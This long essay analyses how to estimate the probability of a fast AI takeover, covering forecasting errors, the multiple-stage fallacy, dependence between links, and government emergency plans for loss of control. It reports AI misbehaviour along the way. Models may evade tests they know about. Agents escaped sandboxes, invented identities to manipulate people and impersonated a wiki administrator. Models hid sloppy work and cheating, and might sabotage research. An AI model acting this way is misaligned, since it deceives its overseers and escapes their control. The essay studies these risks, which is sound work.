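Suppose that one new model in five is dangerous, and that tests catch 90% of the dangerous ones and never fail a safe one. A model that passes then has a 2% chance of being dangerous. If models' awareness of the tests cuts the catch rate to 50%, that chance rises to 11%. The developer sees the same passing result in both cases and may not know which catch rate applies.

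More people are now in a position to notice warning signs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. In November, OpenAI also began letting four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, examine its models and monitoring from within, as it explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These changes could help people see a warning sign and understand it. Outside assessors can warn OpenAI, but OpenAI still decides whether to stop unless a government steps in.

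### What emergency plans exist?

Governments have begun to plan for a loss of control, but their plans still have gaps that would matter in a fast takeover. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also found that governments and companies didn't agree on which abilities or warning signs to look for, and relied mainly on developers to test and monitor their own models. They warned that containment might fail if an AI gained control of substantial resources before anyone detected it. They recommended escalation procedures that companies rehearse regularly, and suggested that governments consider making it compulsory to report AI risks and incidents.

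A year later, Gruetzemacher (2026) still found very little work on what to do once an AI is operating outside human control. His framework covers containing the system, neutralising the threat, and preparing infrastructure and institutions to withstand it.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) names California's Senate Bill 53 among several laws and codes that mention loss of control, but it was written to supply practical tools that policymakers lacked. The European Union requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office "without undue delay". That rule helps governments learn from a slow sequence of failures, but in a takeoff lasting a week, the report might arrive after the outcome was settled.

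China has gone further in including AI in its emergency planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how the country classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters and other national emergencies. A Chinese standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025. Because the guide is for services, it may be of limited use against a system that its developer has not yet released.

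*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined loss of control as one of three scenarios that the US federal government should be ready to detect and handle. RAND has since run exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants play the president's senior security advisers and recommend a response to an AI crisis. These exercises could help the real officials decide faster if they take part or learn the lessons from those who did.

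If an AI had already spread across the world's computers, the remaining options would be drastic. 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan* summarises three that RAND researchers have analysed: using another AI to destroy the rogue one, shutting down the internet, and setting off a nuclear weapon to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Michael Vermeer, a senior researcher at RAND, said that the world is unprepared for such a case. Shutting down the internet or setting off a nuclear weapon would do enormous harm even if the alarm were false, so leaders would want to be very sure before doing either, and a fast takeover would leave them little time to become sure.

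## Does multiplying the steps give too low an answer?

Yudkowsky thinks that people who estimate an event's probability by multiplying one probability for each step, as one could with the five links here, usually end up too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy: someone splits an event into many stages, gives each a probability without properly accounting for the earlier stages having happened, and multiplies until the event looks improbable. If he is right, the low totals from Carlsmith, the superforecasters and Bentham's Bulldog may result more from their method than from the evidence.

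### Six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver listed six stages: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, a winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance of getting through each stage, and multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

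By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but bettors on prediction markets put it at about 75%. This gap is better evidence of a mistake than Trump's eventual victory, since 2% events sometimes happen. The comparison is a little unfair to Silver, because the bettors knew how large Trump's wins had been and which rivals had dropped out. Still, replacing his 25% with the market's 75% would have tripled his original estimate, to 4.7%.

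Yudkowsky finds three faults in this style of reasoning. The first is that people don't properly estimate each step's probability as if the earlier steps had already happened. Silver probably pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already won in several states. Yudkowsky adds that knowing this doesn't fully prevent the mistake, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one.

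People also forget that there may be more than one way to reach the outcome. Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the convention, never took place.

Finally, people avoid extreme probabilities. The market's 75% implied roughly a 90% chance at one remaining stage and 80% at the other, and either figure would have sounded overconfident in a forecast. The resulting underestimate grows with the number of stages. If an event has a true probability of 90% and someone splits it into 24 steps, the steps must average 99.6%. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 95% will get 29% for the event.

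Shading estimates towards the middle doesn't always lower the answer, however. If five steps each have a true probability of 95%, shading them all to 80% cuts the product from 77% to 33%. But if one step really has a 2% chance and a forecaster shades it up to 20%, that alone makes the product ten times too high. Middling numbers make a fast takeover look too unlikely only if most of the steps are likely. A sceptic such as Thorstad, who gave one of Carlsmith's premises 0.1%, would say that middling numbers exaggerate the danger.

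### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky's worst example was a blog post listing about thirty things that might go wrong with cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Jeff Kaufman defended the post point by point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

He had conditioned his estimates, so the chance that his cryonics company would go out of business, for instance, assumed that society had not collapsed first. He thought simulating his brain was unlikely to cost too much, because a world able to attempt it would have very cheap computers. He had considered other routes and gave the main one, reviving the body itself, less than a 0.1% chance. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, since he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up. The one error he admitted was including so many categories for "other" problems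 in his first version that they added up to a 75% chance of failure.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained why Kaufman may still not have conditioned enough on the earlier steps succeeding. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, that might be because cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make nearly all the later failures less likely too. A forecaster would have to make this kind of adjustment at every stage, which is daunting when there are thirty.

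Kaufman pointed out that businesses use this method all the time. A company that wants to know how many visitors to its website will buy something estimates the share who get past each step, which works much better than guessing the total. The analogy is limited because a company can count how many people pass each step and check the result, and nobody can do this for an AI takeover. Another commenter quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters broke questions down this way and that nobody there thought it inaccurate, but this recollection is not a measurement of accuracy. Kaufman asked for more examples of the method succeeding or failing, and two disputed cases are too few to settle how often it goes wrong.

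Some defenders of multiplication use the term "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" for the belief that the chain rule is false. The rule is a theorem, so a critic of an estimate has to show either that a stage is optional or that a particular number is wrong. The three faults Yudkowsky identifies don't justify his advice never to reason by multiplying stages. They show that the inputs are easy to get wrong, but a direct guess at the overall probability can be wrong too.

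### What the psychology suggests

The best-known experiments found the opposite error, in which people judge a combination of claims too likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

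Tversky and Kahneman found the same effect among 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. An extra condition cannot raise a probability, but here it made the story more convincing.

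In the usual account of a fast takeover, an AI escapes, deceives people and attacks suddenly, and each detail helps to explain the next. Someone who judges the whole story at once may therefore overestimate its probability.

Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, found a similar bias with no story involved. She let people choose which of two events to bet on:

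| Event | True probability |
|---|---|
| Drawing a red marble seven times running from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Drawing a red marble once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred the seven successes in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to the "at least one" bet, though the chances of winning ran in the opposite order. They seem to have started from the 90% or the 10% and adjusted too little. Applied to AI, this bias would make people overestimate the probability of the five-link chain. It would also make them underestimate the chance that at least one of several safeguards works, or that AI takes over by at least one of several routes.

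Listing the ways an event could happen, by contrast, makes it seem more likely. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers added up to 73%.

*Fault Trees* (Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, 1978) showed that people also neglect what a list leaves out. The researchers gave people a fault tree of reasons a car might not start, which ended with a branch for "all other problems". People assigned about 8% of the cases to that branch. When the researchers removed three of the main branches, its share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%.

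A list of the steps required for a takeover is also a list of ways it could fail to happen. Spelling out that the jump may never come, that rivals may keep up or that someone may shut the AI down makes a safe outcome easier to picture, which lowers the estimate of takeover. Listing ways an AI might seize power would raise it. The experiments therefore support both camps, because people tend to go too high when they judge the whole story at once and too low when they list the obstacles. But the experiments were about marbles and the deaths of strangers, so they can't show which error is larger for AI takeover.

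### The superforecasters' two answers

Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's argument provides a more direct test. The superforecasters' direct estimate was 1%, about five times the 0.2% product of their median probabilities for the steps. The survey also included a question about whether each forecaster's own product differed from their direct estimate, and in which direction.

The gap looks like the fallacy at work, but a product of medians is not any particular person's answer. Suppose that three forecasters each judge two premises:

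| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| B | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| C | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 18% |

The medians of the two premises multiply to 4%, but the median product is 18%, even though nobody has made a mistake. Multiplying the medians can also give too high an answer. If A had answered 90% for both premises, the medians would multiply to 81%, while the median product would still be 18%.

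Something like the second case seems to have happened in the first round. When the superforecasters worked alone in 2022, their medians for the six premises multiplied to about 0.9%, but their median overall estimate was 0.3%. The gap changed direction between the two rounds, so it is weak evidence that multiplying lowers the answer. A fair test would compare each person's product with the same person's direct estimate. Kokotajlo's direct estimate was about one and a half times his product.

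The wording of the question may matter more than the multiplication. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, arrives by 2070. Their medians for Carlsmith's last five premises, which assume that his kind of AI is feasible by 2070, multiply to about 0.3%. The two answers may be consistent, because the 6% covers another 130 years and a wider range of catastrophes, but the difference means we can conclude little from "about 1%" alone.

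Forecasters can also make large errors without multiplying probabilities. In a separate tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so that July. Whatever caused that error might also explain their low estimates for AI takeover.

### Ten stages to 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) is a good test of the method because several stages of its forecast concern things people can already observe. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would be in large-scale use and would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, with the limit set at $25 an hour. They multiplied ten conditional probabilities and got 0.4%.

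| Stage | Their estimate | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% | Looks more likely |
| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | Largely true for coding and mathematics; unproven for most physical work |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | Looks far more likely |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | Still open |
| Enough chips and power | 46% | Still open, but easier if AI needs less computing |
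| No derailment by regulation | 70% | None so far |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | Some postponed models, but no general halt |
| No derailment by war | 70% | None so far |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | None so far |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% | None so far |

They argued in 2023 that something fundamental was missing from AI's algorithms, because AI still struggled with walking, driving and radiology. Progress since then has been uneven:

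- A humanoid robot finished a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025, though with human helpers and changes of battery.
- By 2025, Waymo's cars were carrying paying passengers without drivers in several American cities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had allowed for this, writing that commercial success for self-driving cars within the decade would not surprise them.
- Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The AI still worked alongside radiologists, as the 2023 forecast had described.

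The argument about learning has held up less well. People need 20 to 30 years of practice to master complex work, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that AGI with human-style learning might arrive by 2043 but not produce trained chemists and lawyers until 2073. They considered practice in simulations and learning by many copies at once as ways to shorten this delay, but doubted that these would work widely enough. Such methods have since worked very well for tasks that a computer can check. Models did much worse on TasteVal when the scoring was hidden, which suggests that the doubt still applies to work without a clear measure of success.

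Their lowest number, 16% for running costs, now looks like the biggest mistake. They started from the computing power of the human brain and concluded that a human-level AI would cost about $1 million an hour on 2023 hardware, so costs would have to fall about 100,000-fold. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold fall would take four and a half years. The cost of doing real jobs may not fall as fast as the cost of answering benchmark questions, and the rate may slow, but there are 16 years left for costs to fall far enough.

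If, for illustration, the first three stages have probabilities of 90%, 75% and 60%, the product rises from 0.4% to about 4%. Cheaper AI also needs fewer chips, so the estimate for chips and power should rise too. Raising that estimate and the one for robots to 80% each brings the product to about 10%, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it unreasonable to exceed.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" considers whether it commits the multiple-stage fallacy by overlooking parallel paths or failing to condition each step on the earlier ones, and concludes that it does neither. The paper certainly tries to avoid these errors. It assumes that a world on track for AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does, and would also face more risk of war and regulation, so conditioning lowered some of its probabilities and raised others. It doesn't consider whether its probabilities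 are too close to 50%. The summaries beside the 60% for algorithms and the 40% for learning both begin "Hard to say", and that kind of uncertainty tends to pull estimates towards 50%. But the 16% for inference costs came from a detailed argument about brains and transistors, and would have been just as wrong in a forecast with one stage.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% is not a suitable estimate for the sudden jump. They note that an AI that destroyed humanity with a single exceptional feat would not need to be cheap, because it would have to do it only once. It might not need robots or a vast supply of chips either. Dropping those three stages and keeping their other numbers raises the product to 9%.

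### Does careful conditioning escape the charge?

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy when he multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get 2.6%. He said in advance that each probability assumed the earlier safeguards had failed. He also argued that Silver's case was different because Trump would probably pass the remaining stages once he had passed three, whereas a misaligned AI that had caused no warning shots might still be unable to defeat humanity.

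Harms accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but thinks this estimate has all three faults. He first objects to a remark that the "outside view" on each step leaves considerable uncertainty. In his example, someone divides the next hundred years into a hundred stages and, knowing nothing in particular about 2093, gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in that year, as in every other. Multiplying these gives a 37% chance of surviving the century, and so a 63% chance of catastrophe. Harms is right that a vague general impression is a poor guide to a late stage, because so much has already happened by then. His example also shows that careless staging can exaggerate danger as easily as understate it.

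Harms's best objection concerns double counting. The blogger gives ordinary training a 70% chance of making AI safe and, if that fails, gives better methods another 70% chance. But the blogger's reasons for the second figure include directing an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, the kind of training that the second stage assumes has already failed. Harms would merge the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success. Merging doesn't change the result, since two separate stages also leave a 9% chance of failure (0.3 × 0.3), but it makes it easier to judge whether there is really a 91% chance that some method works in time.

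A reader of Harms's reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, objected that the blogger had used "RLHF" loosely to mean all of today's ordinary alignment methods. Harms conceded that he had criticized too narrow a set of methods. This weakens his case against the first 70%, because current methods as a whole are better than human feedback alone. But it strengthens his complaint about the second, because if the first stage covers everything that developers now do, its failure leaves fewer methods that might still work.

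Harms also thinks that a 60% chance of a shutdown and ban is far too high. The AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, band together, win, and keep the technology banned. He writes that if each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about one in three. His own criticism of multiplying stages applies to this estimate. People are more likely to notice a frightening AI, and more likely to band together once they have noticed it, so one in three is probably too low if 80% is a fair figure for each step on its own. His list still gives a good reason to doubt the 60%.

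For the last stage, the blogger gives a 20% chance that even advanced AI couldn't defeat humanity, partly because it might need experiments it couldn't run discreetly. Harms answers that by this point people have already failed to catch or stop it, so discretion hardly matters. That is a fair correction, but it doesn't address the blogger's other reason, that there may be no cheap weapon able to kill everyone.

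Harms also argues that the five stages leave out other routes to disaster, such as misuse by people, gradual loss of control, and one rogue AI among many safe ones. These omissions matter for an estimate of the total risk of catastrophe, but much less for an estimate of a fast takeover, which by definition excludes human misuse and gradual routes. The blogger had also estimated the risk from misuse separately, at about 8%.

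The effect of accepting Harms's main corrections is easy to work out. The new numbers here are only illustrations:

| Change to the blogger's figures | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| Better alignment methods work 40% of the time instead of 70% | 5.2% |
| A shutdown and ban happens 33% of the time instead of 60% | 4.3% |
| Advanced AI can defeat humanity 90% of the time instead of 80% | 2.9% |
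| All three changes | 9.8% |

Bentham's Bulldog says his probabilities are conditional, but he still counts some of his reasons twice. His estimate may well be too low by a factor of two to four. Correcting these faults would not bring it close to Yudkowsky's near-certainty. That would require a much lower chance that ordinary training works, and the dispute about training doesn't depend on the number of stages.

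People can also name the fallacy instead of making an argument. The podcast host Liron Shapira, who puts the risk at about 50%, raised the same objection in Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026). He later wrote, under Harms's reply, that he had not been able to pin down what was wrong with the stages until Harms did.

### Checks for an estimator

Using fewer stages leaves less room for small errors to compound. Harms suggests only two stages, whether people build superintelligence and whether it turns out fine if they do. This is a useful check on a longer estimate but a poor replacement for it, because two people who disagree about the second stage can't see whether they disagree about training, warning shots or weapons. An estimator can work through the long version, then the short one, and look for the reason if the results differ.

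The estimator should also estimate the probability of the whole event directly, preferably before multiplying, so that the product doesn't influence the estimate. Modest errors in the stage probabilities can produce a large gap between the two figures. If the direct estimate of a five-stage event is five times the product, raising each stage's probability by a factor of 1.38, for example from 40% to 55%, would close the gap. The direct estimate isn't necessarily more accurate, given what Tversky and Kahneman found about vivid stories, so a gap shows only that at least one of the two figures needs to change.

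Double counting is easier to catch if the estimator writes the reasons for each probability beside it. A reason for safety should appear at only one step, unless it still applies after the earlier safeguard has failed.

Another check is to turn the chain round and estimate the probability of safety, as Carlsmith does in an appendix. His six original figures imply the following ways of avoiding catastrophe by 2070:

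| Where the argument first fails | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody can feasibly build the dangerous kind of AI | 35% |
| People can, but have no strong incentive to | 13% |
| They have, but safe systems are not much harder to build | 31% |
| They are, but no AI does a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power | 7% |
| One does, but humanity keeps control | 8% |
| Humanity loses control, but this is not a catastrophe | 0.3% |
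| Total | 95% |

This is the same arithmetic as before, so it can't correct a bad estimate, but it can make one easier to notice. Someone comfortable with a 5% chance of catastrophe may hesitate to claim a 95% chance of safety, or may doubt that 31% of all futures are safe because alignment turns out not to be much harder than the alternative. If they would put safety at only 80% when asked again, the implied risk is 20%, four times the original figure, and the table shows which rows might account for the difference.

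## How strongly do the links depend on one another?

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each one is conditional on the earlier links holding. Many published figures aren't, because forecasters were asked about one link alone. Such figures set limits on the chance that all five links hold, but don't determine it.

The upper limit is the smallest of the five, as for any conjunctive outcome. The lower limit comes from counting failures. If each link has a 90% chance, each fails 10% of the time. Even if no two ever fail together, the cases in which something fails add up to 50%, so all five links must hold in at least the other 50%. For n links,

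sum of the probabilities − (n − 1) ≤ P(all of them hold) ≤ smallest probability

with zero as the lower limit whenever the left side is negative.

| Probability of each of five links | Lowest possible joint probability | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 80% | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| 50% | 0% | 3% | 50% |

Five links that each have a 50% probability can therefore have any joint probability from 0 to 50%. It would be 50% if a single underlying fact made all five hold or all five fail, and 0 if two of them could not both hold. Multiplying the five probabilities to get 3% is valid only if learning that some links hold does not change the probability of the rest.

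The upper limit is useful even without the other four numbers. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Kokotajlo and Erdil about a software explosion that would pack something like ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. If a sudden jump can't happen any other way in those years, he can't consistently give a fast takeover in the same period more than a 20% chance, whatever he thinks of the other links. Kokotajlo thinks the explosion is more than 50% likely, so he could consistently give a much higher figure.

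### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A sudden jump has a 20% chance, and each of the other four links is more likely if the jump happens. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume those four links are independent of one another once we know whether the jump has happened.

| Link | With a sudden jump | Without one | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single leading system | 70% | 10% | 22% |
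| Misaligned goals | 60% | 30% | 36% |
| Failed response | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Decisive move | 70% | 20% | 30% |

The last column is a weighted average of the other two, with a 20% weight on the jump. For the single leading system, that is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% = 22%.

A fast takeover needs the jump, so only the first column of probabilities matters:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 4.7%

Multiplying the overall probabilities gives a very different answer:

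0.2 × 0.22 × 0.36 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.19%

The second answer is about 25 times too low because it uses the overall figures in the last column. People who answered a separate survey question about each link would correctly give those figures, but the figures mostly describe worlds without a jump, where a fast takeover can't happen. Using the overall figure lowers the answer by a factor of 3.2 for the single leading system, 2.3 for the decisive move, 2 for the failed response and 1.7 for misaligned goals. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 25.

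How far real estimates suffer from this depends on whether a jump would change the other links as much as it does here.

### What a sudden jump would change

The effect on the lead is the easiest to defend, because Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power, and faster growth makes any head start a bigger advantage.

The effect on goals is more disputed. Christiano told Patel that better graders, and fixes for models that earn high scores without doing the task properly, should help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Researchers will have several years to find something better if those generations take that long, but a sudden jump could run through them in weeks. Christiano hopes the AIs themselves would work out a solution during such a jump.

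Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, is more confident about this. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that safety research would largely keep pace with capabilities during an intelligence explosion. The AIs that speed up capabilities research could also speed up safety research. If he is right, a jump barely raises the probability of misaligned goals. In the invented example, that probability after a jump would then be 30% instead of 60%, which would halve the chance of a fast takeover.

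The pace may not be so even. Shah himself says that a model's tendency to misbehave can shift a lot from one version to the next. He was talking about everyday harms, such as a model helping someone write a suicide note. But if this holds more widely, a jump through many versions gives goals more chances to change and leaves less time to test each version.

The other reason is that AIs do worse when nobody can easily check their work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that on large or hard-to-check tasks, current models often do sloppy or incomplete work and make it look good. They also cheat on very difficult tasks, and usually don't mention it when they continue work on the same project. Developers can measure whether a new model is more capable much more easily than they can measure whether a safety method will still work on a system far beyond human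 ability. AI labour may therefore speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

Few people dispute that a jump would make it harder for institutions to respond. Bensinger and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Problem* that the pace of AI had already caught governments and voters "flat-footed", before any intelligence explosion. They also expect AI to spend little time near human level. In Go, programs went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within about a year. Go is a single game with a clear winner, so the example doesn't show that AI would pass through human level that quickly in everything. But a government that waits for human-level AI before acting might have very little time left. Shah also accepts this problem, since he thinks governance needs speeding up, rather than alignment.

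A jump in capability should also make a decisive move easier. Kokotajlo expects many of AI's current weaknesses, such as its need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly once research accelerates. If so, people would lose their current advantages over AI, perhaps before finding replacements. Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that humans would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Its opponents would also have to defend themselves with tools designed against much weaker systems. The need for physical experiments limits this effect.

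### Racing pulls in more than one direction

Competition between developers could make several links more likely at once. A company that fears losing its place has a reason to test and monitor less, and to keep running a model that behaves suspiciously. Drug companies also race to be first, but regulators and the threat of lawsuits keep them testing. Both pressures are much weaker for AI companies.

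Racing may also make it less likely that one system stays in front. Kokotajlo told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI companies aren't trying very hard to prevent theft by China, because many of the precautions would slow them down. A successful theft would narrow the lead, but it could make the response worse. Christiano warned that if such a theft happened during an intelligence explosion, American companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong.

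The effect on the joint probability can be surprising. Suppose that in the invented example there is an even chance of an intense race, which changes the probabilities after a jump as follows:

| Link | Intense race | Little racing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single leading system | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Misaligned goals | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Failed response | 95% | 65% | 80% |

The averages and the 70% for the decisive move are unchanged, but the chance of a fast takeover falls from 4.7% to 4.3%, because AI is most likely to have a close rival in the worlds where it is most dangerous. If racing had no effect on the lead, the chance would rise to 5.0%. Both changes are small next to the effect of the jump. The calculation keeps the chance of a jump at 20%, though racing probably raises it.

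### How some links make others less likely

Misalignment might itself slow down recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AIs build better AIs, a possibility that Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed. A misaligned AI could do careless research or deliberately hold back. The behaviour that Redwood Research describes would slow the loop if it spoiled capabilities research as well as safety research. But poor capabilities work eventually shows up in a model's test scores, and developers have a strong incentive to fix it. They could train a model to do careful research without making its goals any safer.

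In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that many AIs would have good reason not to improve themselves. He starts from the usual reasons for fearing AI: a very capable system can have any goal, it will tend to seek resources and resist being shut down, and nobody knows how to align it reliably. For these reasons, he argues, such a system would threaten a less capable AI as much as it threatens people.

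Salib illustrates this with an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more capable AI with an exact copy of its goal. If the original gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, the new AI gets credit only for its own clips, so the original has created a stronger competitor for steel.

Whether an AI would hold back for this reason depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor. An AI that could improve itself before it saw the danger might go ahead. Salib thinks the safer orders are much more likely, because roughly human-level intelligence is enough to see the danger but has not been enough to solve alignment. He also argues that AIs could cooperate more easily than humans can to avoid an arms race among themselves. He therefore predicts that progress will pause near human level,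 at least if the AIs get their way.

*If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a short forum post, makes the same case. If it is right, the difficulty of alignment makes one link, misaligned goals, more likely and another, a sudden jump, less likely.

An AI could get around Salib's obstacle by running faster or on more chips without changing its goals, or by making only those improvements it could prove safe for itself. More importantly, it doesn't decide whether research happens. Companies assign the work, and an AI that refused might be replaced by a successor whose goals it had no influence over. Helping to build that successor could look like the better option. The TasteVal results show that progress hasn't paused so far, but this is only weak evidence against Salib, because today's models may not have the long-term goals his argument assumes.

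Misalignment that slows research would also change what we can infer from a jump. In the invented example, 60% of jumps come with misaligned goals. If carelessness or sabotage prevented half of the jumps that misaligned AIs would otherwise have driven, the chance of a fast takeover would halve, to 2.4%. Only 43% of the remaining jumps would come with misaligned goals, so a successful jump would be mild evidence that the AI behind it was safe.

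Misaligned goals can make a failed response less likely, because visible misbehaviour can prompt people to respond. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, said in Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra* (2026) that the incident might be "the clearest warning shot we ever get". Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counts three major incidents in which agents escaped their sandboxes, and links them to researchers' calls for a slowdown. In one, agents under test at the UK's AI Security Institute invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. In another, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and made some edits under a copy of an administrator's name, with one Latin letter swapped for a Cyrillic one.

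However, people outside the company can react only to what they hear about. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for months before it became public. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) make a similar complaint about the Hugging Face incident in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, and add that outsiders learned only in August that the situation was worse than OpenAI's first announcements had implied.

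A leader that pulls far ahead may also draw intervention, as Hanson argued in 2008. A government could seize the leading company's data centres, sabotage them or demand a halt. Governments could also intervene through a global treaty, and Patel favours a less hostile approach to China in case one proves necessary. All of these interventions need time and a visible lead. A company that expected intervention might hide its progress, leaving fewer outsiders able to notice a dangerous system. The effect is probably strong if takeoff lasts two years and weak if it lasts two weeks.

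In the invented example, if misalignment prevents half of the jumps it would otherwise have driven, and visible misbehaviour cuts the chance of a failed response from 80% to 60%, these two restraining effects lower the joint probability from 4.7% to 1.8%. That is still about nine times the 0.19% from multiplying the overall probabilities. The restraining effects would have to be much stronger to cancel the effects of a jump on the other links.

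### When the probabilities themselves are uncertain

Links can depend on one another, from our point of view, even if none affects another. Suppose we think two kinds of world are equally likely. In one, each of the five links has an 80% chance of holding, and in the other, each has a 20% chance. Within either world, the links are independent.

Each link then has a 50% chance as far as we know, but the joint probability is about 16%, the average of 33% in the more dangerous world and 0.03% in the safer one. Multiplying the 50% chances together would give only 3%. If we saw the first link hold, we would think the more dangerous world more likely and raise our probability for the second link from 50% to 68%.

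Alex Bates, a health economist, drew a more reassuring conclusion from uncertainty in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 contest essay. Bates asked 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, to estimate the probabilities of six steps based on Carlsmith's premises. The survey covered only catastrophes from out-of-control AI and assumed that artificial general intelligence had already arrived. The product of the average answers was 18.7%. When Bates asked directly for the probability of catastrophe, the average was 23.2%.

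Bates then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, a computer picked one person's answer to the first step at random, did the same separately for each of the other five steps, and multiplied the six answers. Just over half of the results were below 3%, while about one in 20 was 50% or more. The results are lopsided because one very low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. This disappeared when Bates allowed only tiny variations around Carlsmith's own numbers, so it comes from how widely the answers differ.

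Bates's best estimate of the risk was 1.6%. This is the geometric mean of the results, which is strongly influenced by very low values. Their ordinary average was around 15%.

Commenters questioned the choice of average, but the arithmetic mean is the right one for estimating how likely a catastrophe is. If two worlds are equally likely, one with a 30% risk and the other with a 0.1% risk, the geometric mean of their risks is 1.7%. But among a thousand worlds of each kind, about 301 would have a catastrophe, which is 15% of the 2,000. Some forecasters use the geometric mean of odds to combine several people's opinions, but Bates presents the results as a spread of worlds we might be living in.

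The method came from work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no aliens. If there is a 50% chance of ten billion alien civilisations and a 50% chance of none, the average is five billion, which is a bad guide to the chance of seeing any. In Bates's model, however, each result is already a probability, so averaging the results gives the overall probability. Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from changing the kind of average rather than from taking uncertainty into account.

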